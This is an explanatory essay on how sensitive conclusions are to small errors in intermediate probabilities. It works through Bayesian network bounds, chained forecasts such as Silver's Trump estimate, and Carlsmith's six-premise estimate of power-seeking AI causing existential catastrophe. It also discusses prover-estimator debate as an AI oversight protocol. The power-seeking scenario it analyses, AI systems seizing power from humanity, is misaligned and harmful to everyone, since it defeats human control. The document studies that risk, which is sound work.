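# How robust real conclusions are to small errors in intermediate probabilities

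## What it means for a conclusion to survive errors in its steps

People usually reach important conclusions by way of smaller claims, as a doctor does when recommending a biopsy or a jury does when convicting. They are unsure of most of these claims, and the probabilities they assign to them will be somewhat wrong. Sensitivity analysis studies how much a conclusion changes when the numbers it depends on change. Some conclusions survive errors in nearly every number, while others are overturned when a single one shifts by a percentage point or two.

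This is an old problem in logic and statistics. It has recently become a practical one in AI safety, where researchers hope that people can check an AI system's answers by breaking the supporting arguments into pieces small enough to judge. Whether this works depends on how small errors in judging the pieces affect the conclusion.

### The parts of an argument

*Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives an example simple enough to work out in one's head. One of two friends, Andrew or Betty, has promised to pick up a traveller at the airport. The friends are a couple and share a blue car and a red one. Before looking outside, the traveller thinks Andrew and Betty are equally likely to have come. Outside, a blue car is already waiting, and its driver honks. Andrew is twice as likely as Betty to take the blue car. Betty is four times as likely as Andrew to honk, and twice as likely to be there on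 time.

These facts are easiest to combine using odds. The odds of a claim with probability p are p/(1−p), so a probability of 0.50 gives odds of 1 and a probability of 0.80 gives odds of 4. A likelihood ratio is the probability of a piece of evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For the hypothesis that Betty is driving, the blue car has a ratio of 1/2, the honk 4 and the punctuality 2. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, lets us multiply the starting odds of 1 by these ratios. The final odds are 1 × 1/2 × 4 × 2 = 4, or a probability of 0.80. This works only if the three observations are independent once the driver is known, so that Betty, for instance, is no more likely to be late in the blue car than in the red.

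Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum. The log-odds of a claim are the natural logarithm of its odds, and here the sum is 0 − 0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69 = 1.39. Each piece of independent evidence adds or subtracts a fixed amount, whatever the traveller believed beforehand.

Yudkowsky leaves out the possibility that the blue car belongs to a stranger. Suppose the traveller, having seen and heard the car, thinks there is a 0.90 probability that it is the couple's. The claim that Betty is in the car then divides into two subclaims, that the car is the couple's and that, if it is, Betty is driving. The intermediate probabilities are 0.90 and 0.80, and the 0.80 assumes that the car is the couple's. A decomposition is a way of dividing a question into subclaims, together with a rule for combining the answers. The rule here is to multiply, which gives 0.72. Another traveller might first ask whether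 Betty had left work in time, and would then be exposed to different errors.

### Probability, verdict and ranking

"The conclusion" can mean the probability itself, 0.72. It can also mean a yes-or-no verdict that depends on a threshold. If the traveller will send word home that Betty has arrived only when the probability is at least 0.70, the verdict is yes. Or it can mean a ranking of options, such as which friend to ring first, where Betty at 0.72 is well ahead of Andrew at 0.18.

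A perturbation is a small change made to an intermediate probability to see how it affects the conclusion. If the probability that the car is the couple's is lowered from 0.90 to 0.85, Betty's probability drops to 0.68 and the verdict changes to no. The ranking stays the same, because doubt about the car reduces both friends' probabilities by the same proportion and leaves them at 4 to 1. If the car's probability stays at 0.90 and the ratio for the honk is raised from 4 to 5 instead, Betty's probability rises to 0.75. This shift is about the same size, but it changes neither the verdict nor the ranking. Andrew would come out ahead only if the honking ratio fell below 1, which would mean that the traveller had the couple's habits the wrong way round.

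The ranking can also be less robust than the probabilities. If the traveller had been too far away to hear any horn, the two remaining ratios would have cancelled and left each friend at 0.45. A tiny error in either ratio would then determine which friend to ring, but it would change Betty's probability by less than a percentage point. Whether an estimate is fragile therefore depends on what someone plans to use it for.

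Decision analysts routinely distinguish how the value of a decision changes as one input varies from the range of that input over which the current best strategy remains the best. *Sensitivity analysis in decision circuits* (2012) treats the two separately for influence diagrams, which are charts linking choices, uncertain events and payoffs. A large change in value need not change the best strategy, since a plan may lose half its value and still beat every alternative.

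Chan and Darwiche (2011), in *When do Numbers Really Matter?*, studied belief networks, which are diagrams of linked events with a table of probabilities for each. They built a tool that finds how far a single input must change before one hypothesis becomes as likely as another. In a small network about building alarms, the probability of a fire was 0.25 given smoke and no report of people leaving. Raising the initial probability of fire from 0.01 to 0.03 was enough to bring that result to 0.50, above which a fire would be more likely than not.

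### All of ten, or most of eleven

The effect of an error also depends on how the subclaims combine. Suppose a conclusion is true if and only if ten independent subclaims are all true. If each subclaim has a probability of 0.95, the conclusion has a probability of 0.95^10, or about 0.60. If each has a probability of 0.90, the conclusion's probability falls to about 0.35. Someone who accepts any conclusion that is more likely than not would accept this one in the first case but not the second, although both 0.95 and 0.90 could be described as "very probable" in conversation.

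The next example is a conclusion that is true if a majority of eleven independent subclaims, at least six, are true. If each subclaim has probability p, the conclusion's probability is the sum, for k from 6 to 11, of C(11,k) p^k (1−p)^(11−k), where C(11,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the eleven subclaims. Again lowering p from 0.95 to 0.90 leaves the conclusion's probability above 0.999.

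| The conclusion needs | Each subclaim at 0.95 | Each subclaim at 0.90 | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| all ten subclaims | 0.60 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| at least six of eleven | 0.999994 | 0.9997 | 3.9 |

Most of the difference comes from how the average number of false subclaims compares with the number needed to overturn the conclusion. Among the ten subclaims, the average rises from 0.5 to 1, and one false subclaim is enough to overturn the conclusion. Among the eleven, the average rises from 0.55 to 1.1, but six must be false to overturn it.

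The last column of the table is a reason not to read too much into this. Measured in log-odds, the majority conclusion moved almost four times as far as the ten-step one. Its chance of being wrong rose from about 6 in a million to about 3 in 10,000, roughly a fiftyfold increase. That wouldn't matter for most purposes, but it would matter to an engineer who tolerates one failure in 10,000, because the design met that standard before the change and doesn't after it. The ten-step conclusion never came near the standard, so the engineer would reject it both before and after the change. Chan and Darwiche list three things people might mean by a change that does not matter: a small absolute change in the probability, a small relative change in the probability, or a small relative change in the odds. The probability of the majority-of-eleven conclusion changed little in absolute or relative terms,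 but its odds changed a lot.

The lottery paradox has the same structure as the ten-step case. In a lottery with a million tickets, each ticket will almost certainly lose, yet the conclusion that they will all lose is almost certainly false. Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, explains that the uncertainty of a validly drawn conclusion, meaning one minus its probability, can never exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. Two premises at 0.99 therefore guarantee a conclusion of at least 0.98. Adams and Levine state the same theorem and point out that the paradox needs a conclusion that depends on many premises, so the conclusion of a short valid argument from near-certain premises is still highly probable.

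Edgington's guarantee is weak because it does not require independence. Ten premises at 0.95 guarantee a probability of at least 0.50 for the conclusion, but for ten at 0.90 the lower bound is zero. The conclusion may still be more probable than these bounds, since it may be true for reasons unrelated to the premises. Without independence, the conclusion that rests on a majority of eleven subclaims can also become less probable. If false subclaims came in batches of six, its probability with each subclaim at 0.90 could be as low as 0.82. This is why correlated errors, which tend to occur together because the estimates share a source, matter so much for pooled evidence.

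Real arguments usually mix the two structures. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drug that two thirds of the published studies find effective. Critical flaws in fewer than a sixth of all the studies cannot overturn that majority. But someone first had to decide what "effective" meant and which studies addressed it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, expects most reasoning in practice to contain at least one unstable point of this kind. *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of its research agenda, describes someone who elaborates a problem before presenting several pieces of evidence. A mistake in the elaboration could undermine everything after it. If the conclusion needs that opening step, and the step has a probability of 0.90, the conclusion cannot have a probability above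 0.90, however much evidence follows.

### How small is a small error?

Percentage points are a poor measure of the size of an error in a probability. Going from 0.50 to 0.51 raises the odds by 4 per cent, while going from 0.01 to 0.02 doubles them. In log-odds, the changes are 0.04 and 0.70, so the second is more than seventeen times as large. Going from 0.01 to 0 is worse, because no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero. Chan and Darwiche give a less extreme example, in which a change from 0.10 to 0.15 is 0.462 in log-odds and one from 0.40 to 0.45 is only 0.205. Yudkowsky observes that on the ordinary scale, one in a hundred and one in a million are about as far apart as 10 and 11 per cent, but people would treat the first two very differently as chances of a reactor accident.

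When a probability is used only to calculate an expected cost, an error of a given size matters equally anywhere on the scale. An extra 0.01 chance of losing £1,000 adds £10 to the expected cost whether the original probability was near 0 or near 1. The log-odds scale is useful when further evidence will multiply the odds, as happens with nearly every intermediate probability in a chain of inference.

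The deciban, which Alan Turing used to measure evidence in wartime codebreaking, is a natural unit for the smallest errors. Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II*, recalls that Turing measured evidence as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so one deciban multiplies the odds by about 1.26 and ten decibans multiply them by ten. Good, who was Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, thought that a deciban or half a deciban was about the smallest change in the weight of evidence that human intuition can perceive. One deciban takes a probability of 0.50 to about 0.56, one of 0.95 to 0.96, and one of 0.01 to just under 0.013. Good reports no experiment to support his observation about intuition, but it sets a sensible lower limit on the errors to consider. If a deciban's error in one input changes a conclusion, the conclusion depends on a difference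 that the person supplying the input may be unable to perceive.

Realistic errors are often larger. The step from 0.95 to 0.90 is a little over three decibans, and few people could defend one of those figures against the other for a one-off event. A hospital that has counted ten thousand cases can estimate a probability far more precisely than that, and someone guessing at a foreign government's motives will probably do worse, so what counts as a small error depends on where the number came from. A conclusion is robust if it survives realistic errors in its intermediate probabilities, and fragile otherwise. Edgington applies the same test to the theory of uncertain reasoning itself. Exact degrees of belief are an idealisation, and if a result depends on small numerical differences, those differences may come only from the idealisation.

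Chan and Darwiche proved that changing the probability of one yes-or-no input never changes the conclusion's log-odds by more than the input's log-odds changed. When several inputs are wrong, the limit is the sum of their separate changes, which allows many small errors to add up to a large one.

### Robust questions and the oversight of AI

Whether real questions look more like the ten steps or the majority of eleven is largely an empirical matter, to be settled field by field. It is harder to say whether anyone can tell which kind a question is before its answer is known. Readers can usually count the subclaims in an argument, but they can't as easily tell whether the errors in those subclaims are independent, or whether the same question could be broken down in a way that is less sensitive to errors.

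Both matters affect prover-estimator debate, an oversight protocol in which one AI breaks a claim into subclaims and another gives probabilities for them. The guarantee that an honest prover can win holds only if its argument is stable, which roughly means that small errors in the subclaims' probabilities have only small effects on the answer to the main claim. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) illustrates this with an argument in which someone who believes each subclaim at 0.90 should believe the main claim at, say, 0.95. The majority of eleven easily meets that standard, while the ten-step argument reaches only 0.35. Brown-Cohen and Irving acknowledge that their work leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice, and UK AISI adds that people will not know in advance whether debate can correctly solve a given problem.

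The risk also arises outside debate. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI systems doing safety research could produce individually correct results which someone then combines into an overconfident assessment of safety. Prover-estimator debate errs toward caution because it rejects an argument whose only workable decompositions are unstable, even when the conclusion is true. How much this limits its usefulness depends on how many of the questions people most need answered rely on such arguments.

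## How far one wrong probability can move a conclusion

In a Bayesian network (also called a belief network), an arrow from one event to another means that the first directly influences the second. Each event has a table that gives its probability for every combination of outcomes of the events that point to it. Multiplying one entry from each table gives the probability of one combination of outcomes for the whole network. The probability of a conclusion given some evidence is the total probability of the combinations that fit both, divided by the total probability of those that fit the evidence. Each table entry is an intermediate probability, or input. Inputs usually come from data or experts. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025) describes experiments on eighty real networks with language models as a third source.

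### A report without smoke

The alarm network that Chan and Darwiche used has six events. Fire and tampering can each set off the alarm, and fire also produces smoke. The alarm makes people leave the building, and someone may then report that they are leaving. Fire has a probability of 0.01 and tampering 0.02. The probability of a report is 0.75 if people are leaving and 0.01 if they aren't.

If a report comes in and there is no smoke, the probability of tampering is 0.50 and that of fire is 0.03. Chan and Darwiche wanted the probability of tampering to be at least 0.65. Their tool, SamIam, found that they could achieve this by changing a single input, either raising the initial probability of tampering from 0.02 to 0.036 or lowering the false-report rate from 0.01 to 0.0047. No change to the tables for fire, smoke, the alarm or leaving would have been enough.

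Each change is smaller than two percentage points but moves the conclusion by fifteen. The evidence has a probability of about 0.55 if someone has tampered with the alarm and about 0.011 if nobody has, so the likelihood ratio is about 49. The initial odds of tampering are 1 to 49, which makes the final odds almost exactly even. Raising the initial probability to 0.036 changes the initial odds to about 1 to 27 and the final odds to 1.8. Lowering the false-report rate raises the likelihood ratio instead. If nobody has tampered, false reports account for almost nine tenths of the probability of the evidence, so roughly halving their rate nearly doubles the ratio. A building manager probably couldn't tell a tampering rate of 0.020 from one of 0.036 without years of records.

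### The bound and its proof

Let p be an input with two possible answers, yes and no, and let q be the probability of the conclusion. Chan and Darwiche first proved a limit on the slope, meaning the number of points q moves for each point p moves when the change is very small:

|dq/dp| ≤ q(1−q) / (p(1−p))

The right-hand side contains nothing about the network except p and q. Someone who has never seen the diagram can therefore calculate it.

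The proof starts from the fact that each complete story uses a given input at most once. Its probability contains a factor of p, a factor of 1−p, or neither. Adding up stories therefore always gives a straight-line function of p. The odds of the conclusion are one such sum divided by another, and dividing both by 1−p puts them in the form

q/(1−q) = (At + B) / (Ct + D), where t = p/(1−p)

Here t is the odds of the input, and A, B, C and D are non-negative numbers that do not depend on p. If t rises by a small percentage, the numerator rises by At/(At+B) of that percentage and the denominator by Ct/(Ct+D) of it. Both shares lie between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between −1 and 1. The odds of the conclusion therefore cannot change by a larger percentage than the odds of the input, which is the slope limit in another form. Chan and Darwiche's proof uses probabilities rather than odds,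 and relies repeatedly on the fact that the probability of two events both happening cannot exceed the probability of either one.

For larger changes, they moved the q terms to one side and the p terms to the other and integrated from the old values to the new. The integral of 1/(p(1−p)) is the log-odds of p, so the result is the bound on log-odds mentioned earlier:

|change in ln(q/(1−q))| ≤ |change in ln(p/(1−p))|

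Renooij and van der Gaag (2012) showed in *Evidence-invariant Sensitivity Bounds* that the slope limit also applies to inputs with more than two possible answers, as long as the probabilities of the other answers keep the same proportions to one another when one answer's probability changes.

In the alarm example, changing the false-report rate by 0.76 in log-odds moves the conclusion by 0.62. Changing the initial probability of tampering moves the conclusion by exactly the same amount as the input, as Bayes' rule requires, because the input is the conclusion's own starting probability. The same bound covers every other conclusion in the network. The probability of fire was 0.029 before the change to tampering, and the bound guarantees that it stays between 0.016 and 0.053. It actually falls to 0.021.

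Relative changes in the probabilities themselves follow no such simple rule. If an input probability is at or below 0.50, a very small relative change in it can produce at most twice that relative change in the conclusion's probability. A larger change can exceed that limit. Chan and Darwiche found a case where raising an input from 0.50 to 0.60, a 20 per cent increase, raised the conclusion's probability by 49 per cent.

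### Extreme inputs and middling conclusions

The slope limit is large when p is close to 0 or 1 and q is not. The table gives its value for several combinations of p and q. The values for an input of 0.99 are the same as for an input of 0.01.

| Input | Conclusion at 0.50 | Conclusion at 0.90 | Conclusion at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 0.10 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 25 | 9.1 | 1.0 |
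| 0.001 | 250 | 90 | 9.9 |

Chan and Darwiche constructed an abstract case that reaches the limit exactly, and two pressure gauges can illustrate it. Each gauge fails with a tiny probability ε, independently of the other. The gauges disagree, and the engineer knows that exactly one has failed. Either A has failed and B is working, or the reverse, and each possibility had a starting probability of ε(1−ε). The probability that A is the broken one is therefore 0.5. If the engineer had set A's failure probability to 0 instead of ε, it would be 0. However small ε is, changing that one input by ε moves the conclusion by 0.5.

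This does not violate the bound, because going from any positive probability to zero is an infinite change in log-odds. But a much smaller mistake can also mislead the engineer. If A's failure rate is two in a million rather than one in a million, the probability that A has failed is 0.67. Very few people could justify either figure for a particular gauge.

Before the gauges disagreed, an error of one in a million was harmless. Renooij and van der Gaag explain why. If nobody has observed anything that depends on an input, directly or through other events, the conclusion is a straight-line function of that input. The line must stay between 0 and 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, so its slope cannot be steeper than 1. An error of one percentage point in the input then moves the conclusion by at most one point, however extreme the input is. Steeper slopes require evidence, and very steep ones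 require evidence that was improbable beforehand, because calculating the conclusion then involves dividing by the probability of that evidence. The report without smoke had a probability of only about 0.02. After a surprising observation, the small probabilities that nobody had much reason to estimate carefully are worth rechecking.

Conclusions near 0 or 1 are safer in absolute terms. An input at 0.01 can have a slope of 25 for a conclusion at 0.50, but no more than 1 for a conclusion at 0.99. Chan and Darwiche suggest that this is why earlier experiments with noisy medical networks found diagnoses at 0.90 or above to be robust. This is little help to someone who cares about the remaining doubt, because a small absolute change can still be large relative to that doubt.

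### How much error is acceptable

The bound can also be run backwards, from a tolerable change in the conclusion to a tolerable error in an input. Chan and Darwiche took a diagnosis at 0.90 and asked what would guarantee that it stayed within 0.05 of that figure. Rising to 0.95 is a change of 0.75 in log-odds, while falling to 0.85 is a change of only 0.46. An error is therefore more likely to drag a confident diagnosis down by five points than to push it up by five. For a conclusion at 0.60 with the same tolerance, the corresponding figures are 0.21 and 0.20. Converting the smaller figure in each case back into probabilities gives these ranges:

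| Input | Safe range, conclusion at 0.90 | Safe range, conclusion at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.39 to 0.61 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 0.10 | 0.065 to 0.15 | 0.083 to 0.12 |
| 0.01 | 0.0063 to 0.0158 | 0.0082 to 0.0122 |

Good thought that a deciban, or 0.23 in log-odds, was about the smallest change in evidence that people can perceive. An error of two decibans in any one input would move the conclusion at 0.90 by no more than five points. The conclusion at 0.60 might move by more than that after an error too small for the estimator to notice, since even one deciban could be enough.

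The most likely answer often stays the same even when its probability changes. Renooij and van der Gaag derived a formula for how far an input can move before a different answer might become the most likely one. For an input at 0.10 and a yes-or-no conclusion at 0.80, the formula gives a safe range of about 0.03 to 0.31, so the input could triple without changing the answer. (Their worked example gives an upper limit of 0.369, which is too high because the conclusion could already be down to 0.50 when the input reaches 0.31.) If the conclusion were at 0.51, even a very small error in the input could change the answer.

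### Several wrong inputs

When several inputs are wrong, the conclusion's log-odds shift by at most the sum of the inputs' log-odds shifts. This is because the inputs can be corrected one at a time. After each correction, the network is still a Bayesian network with slightly different numbers, so the bound for a single input also applies to the next correction.

In the gauge example, the error in the conclusion can be as large as the sum of the errors in the inputs. The odds that A has failed are A's odds of failure divided by B's, so if the engineer has underestimated A's failure rate and overestimated B's, the two errors add in full.

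In most arguments, though, the sum is far too pessimistic. Take the ten-step argument, in which all ten subclaims must be true. Lowering each subclaim from 0.95 to 0.90 is a shift of 0.75 in log-odds, and ten such shifts add up to 7.5. The bound would allow the conclusion to fall from 0.60 to below 0.001, but it actually falls to 0.35, a shift of about 1.0. In a chain of independent steps, a small shift in one step moves the conclusion by only (1−p)/(1−q) times as much, where p is the step's probability and q is the conclusion's. At the starting values this is 0.05/0.40, or one eighth. The effect is limited because each step accounts for only a small part of the doubt about the conclusion.

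More generally, the bound ignores how an input is connected to the conclusion. In the earlier case of smoke but no report, tripling the initial probability of fire was enough to make fire as likely as not, a shift of 1.1 in the conclusion. Chan and Darwiche found four other single changes that would do the same:

| Input | Old value | New value needed | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.1 |
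| Smoke without a fire | 0.01 | 0.003 | 1.2 |
| Tampering | 0.02 | 0.80 | 5.3 |
| Report when nobody is leaving | 0.01 | 0.776 | 5.8 |
| People leaving without an alarm | 0.001 | 0.923 | 9.4 |

The probability of people leaving without an alarm would have to rise from 0.001 to an absurd 0.923 to change the conclusion. Going by the bound alone, we would have to worry about any input that might be off by 1.1, which here means a rise to only 0.003. Only the first two inputs in the table are worth rechecking.

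Errors can also cancel. In *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks*, Chan and Darwiche (2012) considered the same building when people are leaving and there is no smoke, in which case the probability of fire is 0.052. Lowering the initial probability of fire to 0.0047 would reduce this to 0.025, and so would raising the initial probability of tampering to 0.0439. Suppose that both initial probabilities should have been twice as high, perhaps because the figures came from a better-run building. The summed bound would allow a probability of fire anywhere from 0.013 to 0.18, but calculating it from the tables gives 0.054. The probability barely changes because fire and tampering are rival explanations of the same evidence.

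Even when every input's error carries through to the conclusion in full, independent errors usually cancel in part. If 25 inputs are each off by 0.2 in a random direction, the worst case is a shift of 5, but the typical shift is about 1, because the typical total of independent errors grows with the square root of their number. If one overconfident person supplied all 25 figures and erred in the same direction each time, the shift is the full 5.

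Slopes measured in a real network suggest that a conclusion can be far less sensitive to an input than the general bound allows. Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli (2023), in *The YODO algorithm*, analysed a network with 183 inputs, built from data on 190 countries, that estimates the risk of a humanitarian crisis. For the probability that a country with a high risk of flooding also has a high overall risk, the steepest slope was 0.914. The input with that slope was 0.0012, the probability that a country with a low deprivation score has a high overall risk. For an input that small, the general bound allows a slope of at least 75 for any conclusion between 0.10 and 0.90. Reclassifying a single country could easily make this input several times larger, but the conclusion would still move by slightly less than the input did. When they looked at earthquakes instead of floods, 30 of the 183 inputs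 had no effect.

Analysts who have the full network can therefore do much better than the bound by calculating the effects directly. They mostly vary one input at a time because, as *The diameter of a stochastic matrix* (2024) explains, varying several together takes far more computation. This can lead them to underestimate how much errors matter. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli, 2024) describes a small network with two medical tests and a disease. Each test's probability of being positive has a slope of 0.06 or less, but raising both probabilities together makes the disease much more likely. In the alarm network, tampering has a probability of 0.029 when there is smoke and people are leaving. Changing any single entry in the alarm's table cannot lower this to 0.01, but changing several at once can.

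## Forecasts built as chains of steps

Forecasters often describe a path to an event, give a probability for each step, and multiply the probabilities. This resembles the ten-step argument, except that the steps do not have to be independent, because each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. For three steps, P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B). This rule is exact however closely the steps are connected, so any error in the answer comes from the probabilities or the choice of path.

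### How errors build up in a product

In a product, what matters is the relative error, meaning the error as a share of the number itself. Lowering 0.40 to 0.30 is a relative error of 25 per cent, while lowering 0.95 to 0.85 is one of about 11 per cent. If P is the product of p₁ to pₙ, then ln P is the sum of their logarithms. A small change in the logarithm of a number equals its relative change, which gives

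dP/P = dp₁/p₁ + dp₂/p₂ + … + dpₙ/pₙ

Suppose a slightly too sceptical forecaster sets each of twenty probabilities too low by 5 per cent of its value. Their product is then 0.95^20, or about 0.36, times its correct value. If each probability is instead too high or too low at random, most of the errors cancel and the product is typically wrong by about 22 per cent, which is 5 per cent times the square root of twenty.

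In the earlier chain of ten steps at 0.95, an error in one step shifted the conclusion by only an eighth as much in log-odds, because the step was nearly certain. By the same formula, a step at 0.40 in a chain whose conclusion is at 0.05 passes on 0.60/0.95 of its error, or almost two thirds. Forecasts of unusual events tend to contain several steps this uncertain.

### Six premises about AI

In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, who worked on existential risk at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability that AI systems would seek power in unintended ways and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe is an event that drastically reduces the value of the future open to humanity. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science or hacking, make plans, and understand what power would let them do. He divided the claim into six premises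 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. Multiplying the six probabilities gives 5.1 per cent.

Suppose he had erred in the same direction on all six premises. Raising each probability by ten percentage points, with the last capped at 100 per cent, gives 12.7 per cent, and lowering each by ten points gives 1.6 per cent. The results differ by a factor of almost eight, although few people could explain why the probability of a premise about the coming decades should be 40 per cent rather than 50. If the first, third and fifth probabilities go up by ten points and the others go down, the result is 6.1 per cent. The opposite pattern gives 3.3 per cent.

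Carlsmith also tried low-end and high-end figures for his premises, and the results ranged from about 1 per cent to about 40 per cent. He admitted that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 per cent. Raising the probability of each of the first five premises by a seventh, for example from 40 per cent to about 46, would have been enough to produce that increase.

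Open Philanthropy also asked reviewers for their own probabilities. The overall estimates of the twelve whose reviews it published ranged from 0.00002 per cent to more than 77 per cent. The table compares Carlsmith's figures with those of three reviewers, in per cent.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Lower reviewer | Higher reviewer | Mixed reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65 | 30 | 65 | 90 |
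| There are strong incentives to build them | 80 | 80 | 90 | 50 |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40 | 15 | 75 | 80 |
| Some seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65 | 50 | 90 | 10 |
| Humanity permanently loses power | 40 | 30 | 80 | 90 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95 | 75 | 95 | 70 |
| All six | 5 | 0.4 | 30 | 2 |

The mixed reviewer disagreed with Carlsmith by at least 25 points on every premise, but reached a final estimate within a few points of his because the disagreements alternated in direction. The higher reviewer agreed with him exactly on two premises, but reached a final estimate nearly six times his because the reviewer's figures for the other four were all higher. Five of the twelve reviewers differed from Carlsmith in only one direction. Three of them, including one who used a shorter list of premises,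 were always at or above his figures, and two were always at or below them. One would expect this if a general attitude, such as confidence in society's ability to correct its mistakes, affects several premises at once. Twelve people are too few to prove it, and some of these differences are presumably well-argued disagreements rather than errors.

Splitting a forecast into a chain of steps may also bias the answer. In two cases, multiplying the steps gave a lower number than the overall estimate. One reviewer's probabilities for the six premises multiply to 44 per cent, but the reviewer's overall estimate was 65 per cent. In 2023 the forecasting firm Good Judgment put the premises to 21 superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting. Their median overall estimate was 1 per cent, but their median probabilities for the premises multiply to only 0.2 per cent. Both gaps could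 have other explanations. The reviewer may have counted catastrophes that do not need all six premises, as Carlsmith did when he suggested adding a percentage point or two to his own total, and the product of several medians need not equal the median of the products.

### Trump's six stages

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. As Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts, Silver thought Trump had to survive six stages: a free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates and the endgame. He gave Trump at best a 50 per cent chance at each, and 0.5^6 is about 0.016, or roughly 2 per cent. By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures then implied that Trump had a 25 per cent chance of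 passing the last two, but prediction markets put his chances at about 75 per cent.

Yudkowsky considered this a clear example of what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone divides an event into stages, gives each a probability and multiplies them into a small number. In his view, people who do this estimate the later stages without assuming that the earlier ones succeeded, or they assume it but adjust their estimates too little. He says they also overlook other routes to the outcome and avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone can make an event look improbable by listing more stages.

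Trump's case shows how much failing to update can matter. Suppose a forecaster in August 2015 gives a 0.90 probability that Trump is a weak candidate, with a 0.45 chance of passing any given stage, and a 0.10 probability that he is a strong one, with a 0.95 chance at each. Considered on its own, every stage has a probability of 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.95, which is 0.50. But each success is evidence that Trump is strong, so the probability of passing the next stage rises from 0.50 at the first to 0.55, 0.62, 0.71, 0.79 and finally 0.86. The product is 0.08, about five times Silver's figure, and after four successes the chance of passing the last two is 0.68. A forecaster who used 0.50 for all six stages would greatly underestimate Trump's chance of nomination, even though 0.50 is correct for each stage considered on its own.

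The reluctance to give extreme probabilities works differently. Suppose an event with a true probability of 0.90 requires 24 steps, so that the steps must average about 0.996 each. Someone who gives each step 0.95, believing that no one should be more confident than that about a single step, will estimate the event's probability at 0.29.

Trump's nomination alone cannot show that 2 per cent was too low, since events with that probability sometimes happen. Arbital accepts that a low initial figure may have been reasonable and instead criticises the 25 per cent implied after four stages. That criticism is stronger, although market traders had also seen how Trump won, which Silver could not have known in August.

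Silver himself thought he had made a mistake. *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016) quotes him as saying in May 2016 that 10 or 15 per cent would have been appropriate. Raising the probability of each of the six stages from 0.50 to 0.70 gives a result in that range, because 0.7^6 is about 0.12. The six estimates were probably all too low because they rested on the same general impression of Trump. Morris (2016) recalls that Silver's team had compared Trump to Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann, two earlier candidates whose campaigns had proved flimsy. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes Silver admitting that the early forecasts were not based on a statistical model, and Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, argued that the data had long pointed towards Trump.

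### Is decomposition to blame?

Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, so that he could be frozen after death and later revived. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps and had said so in a footnote. He had left out alternative routes because he thought them far less likely than the main one. For example, he put the chance of physical revival below 0.1 per cent because the chemicals that protect frozen tissue are so toxic. He had also wanted cryonics to work, and had decided before making the estimate what probability would persuade him to sign up.

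These replies deal with most of the charges, but conditioning remains a problem. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3 per cent chance that his freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, the likely explanation is that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, and in that world someone is also more likely to develop the technology for revival. A forecaster would have to imagine that world before estimating the later steps. Kaufman agrees that this is very hard, and considers it a reason to take such predictions less seriously. He also found that the many "other" categories in his first version added up to a 75 per cent chance of failure on their own, and he corrected this in a later version.

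Kaufman still thinks that decomposition is usually a good method, and his best example comes from business. Companies estimate what share of people will complete a purchase by multiplying the shares who get through each step before it. He reports that these estimates do much better than guesses at the overall rate, though he gives no figures. The example supports one-off forecasts less than it seems to, because a company can measure its conditional probabilities by counting how many customers reached the payment page and how many of those paid. A forecaster judging Carlsmith's fourth premise has no such counts and has to imagine that the first three came true.

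Other support for decomposition is anecdotal. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that the best forecasters there used decomposition all the time. They may have succeeded because of it, or because they were good enough to avoid its pitfalls. Kaufman rightly points out that two alleged failures, one of which he disputes, cannot show whether decomposition helps on average. Avoiding decomposition does not remove the difficulty, because a direct guess can conceal that several things must all go a certain way, as Carlsmith points out.

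### Uncertain factors and an empty galaxy

So far each step has had a single number, but a forecaster might prefer to give a range, and in some problems this changes the answer completely. The Drake equation estimates the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy by multiplying seven factors: the rate at which stars form, the fraction with planets, the number of habitable planets around each of those stars, the fractions of these planets that develop life, then intelligence, then detectable technology, and how long a civilisation remains detectable. Many published estimates are large, yet nobody has found any sign of another civilisation, a conflict known as the Fermi paradox.

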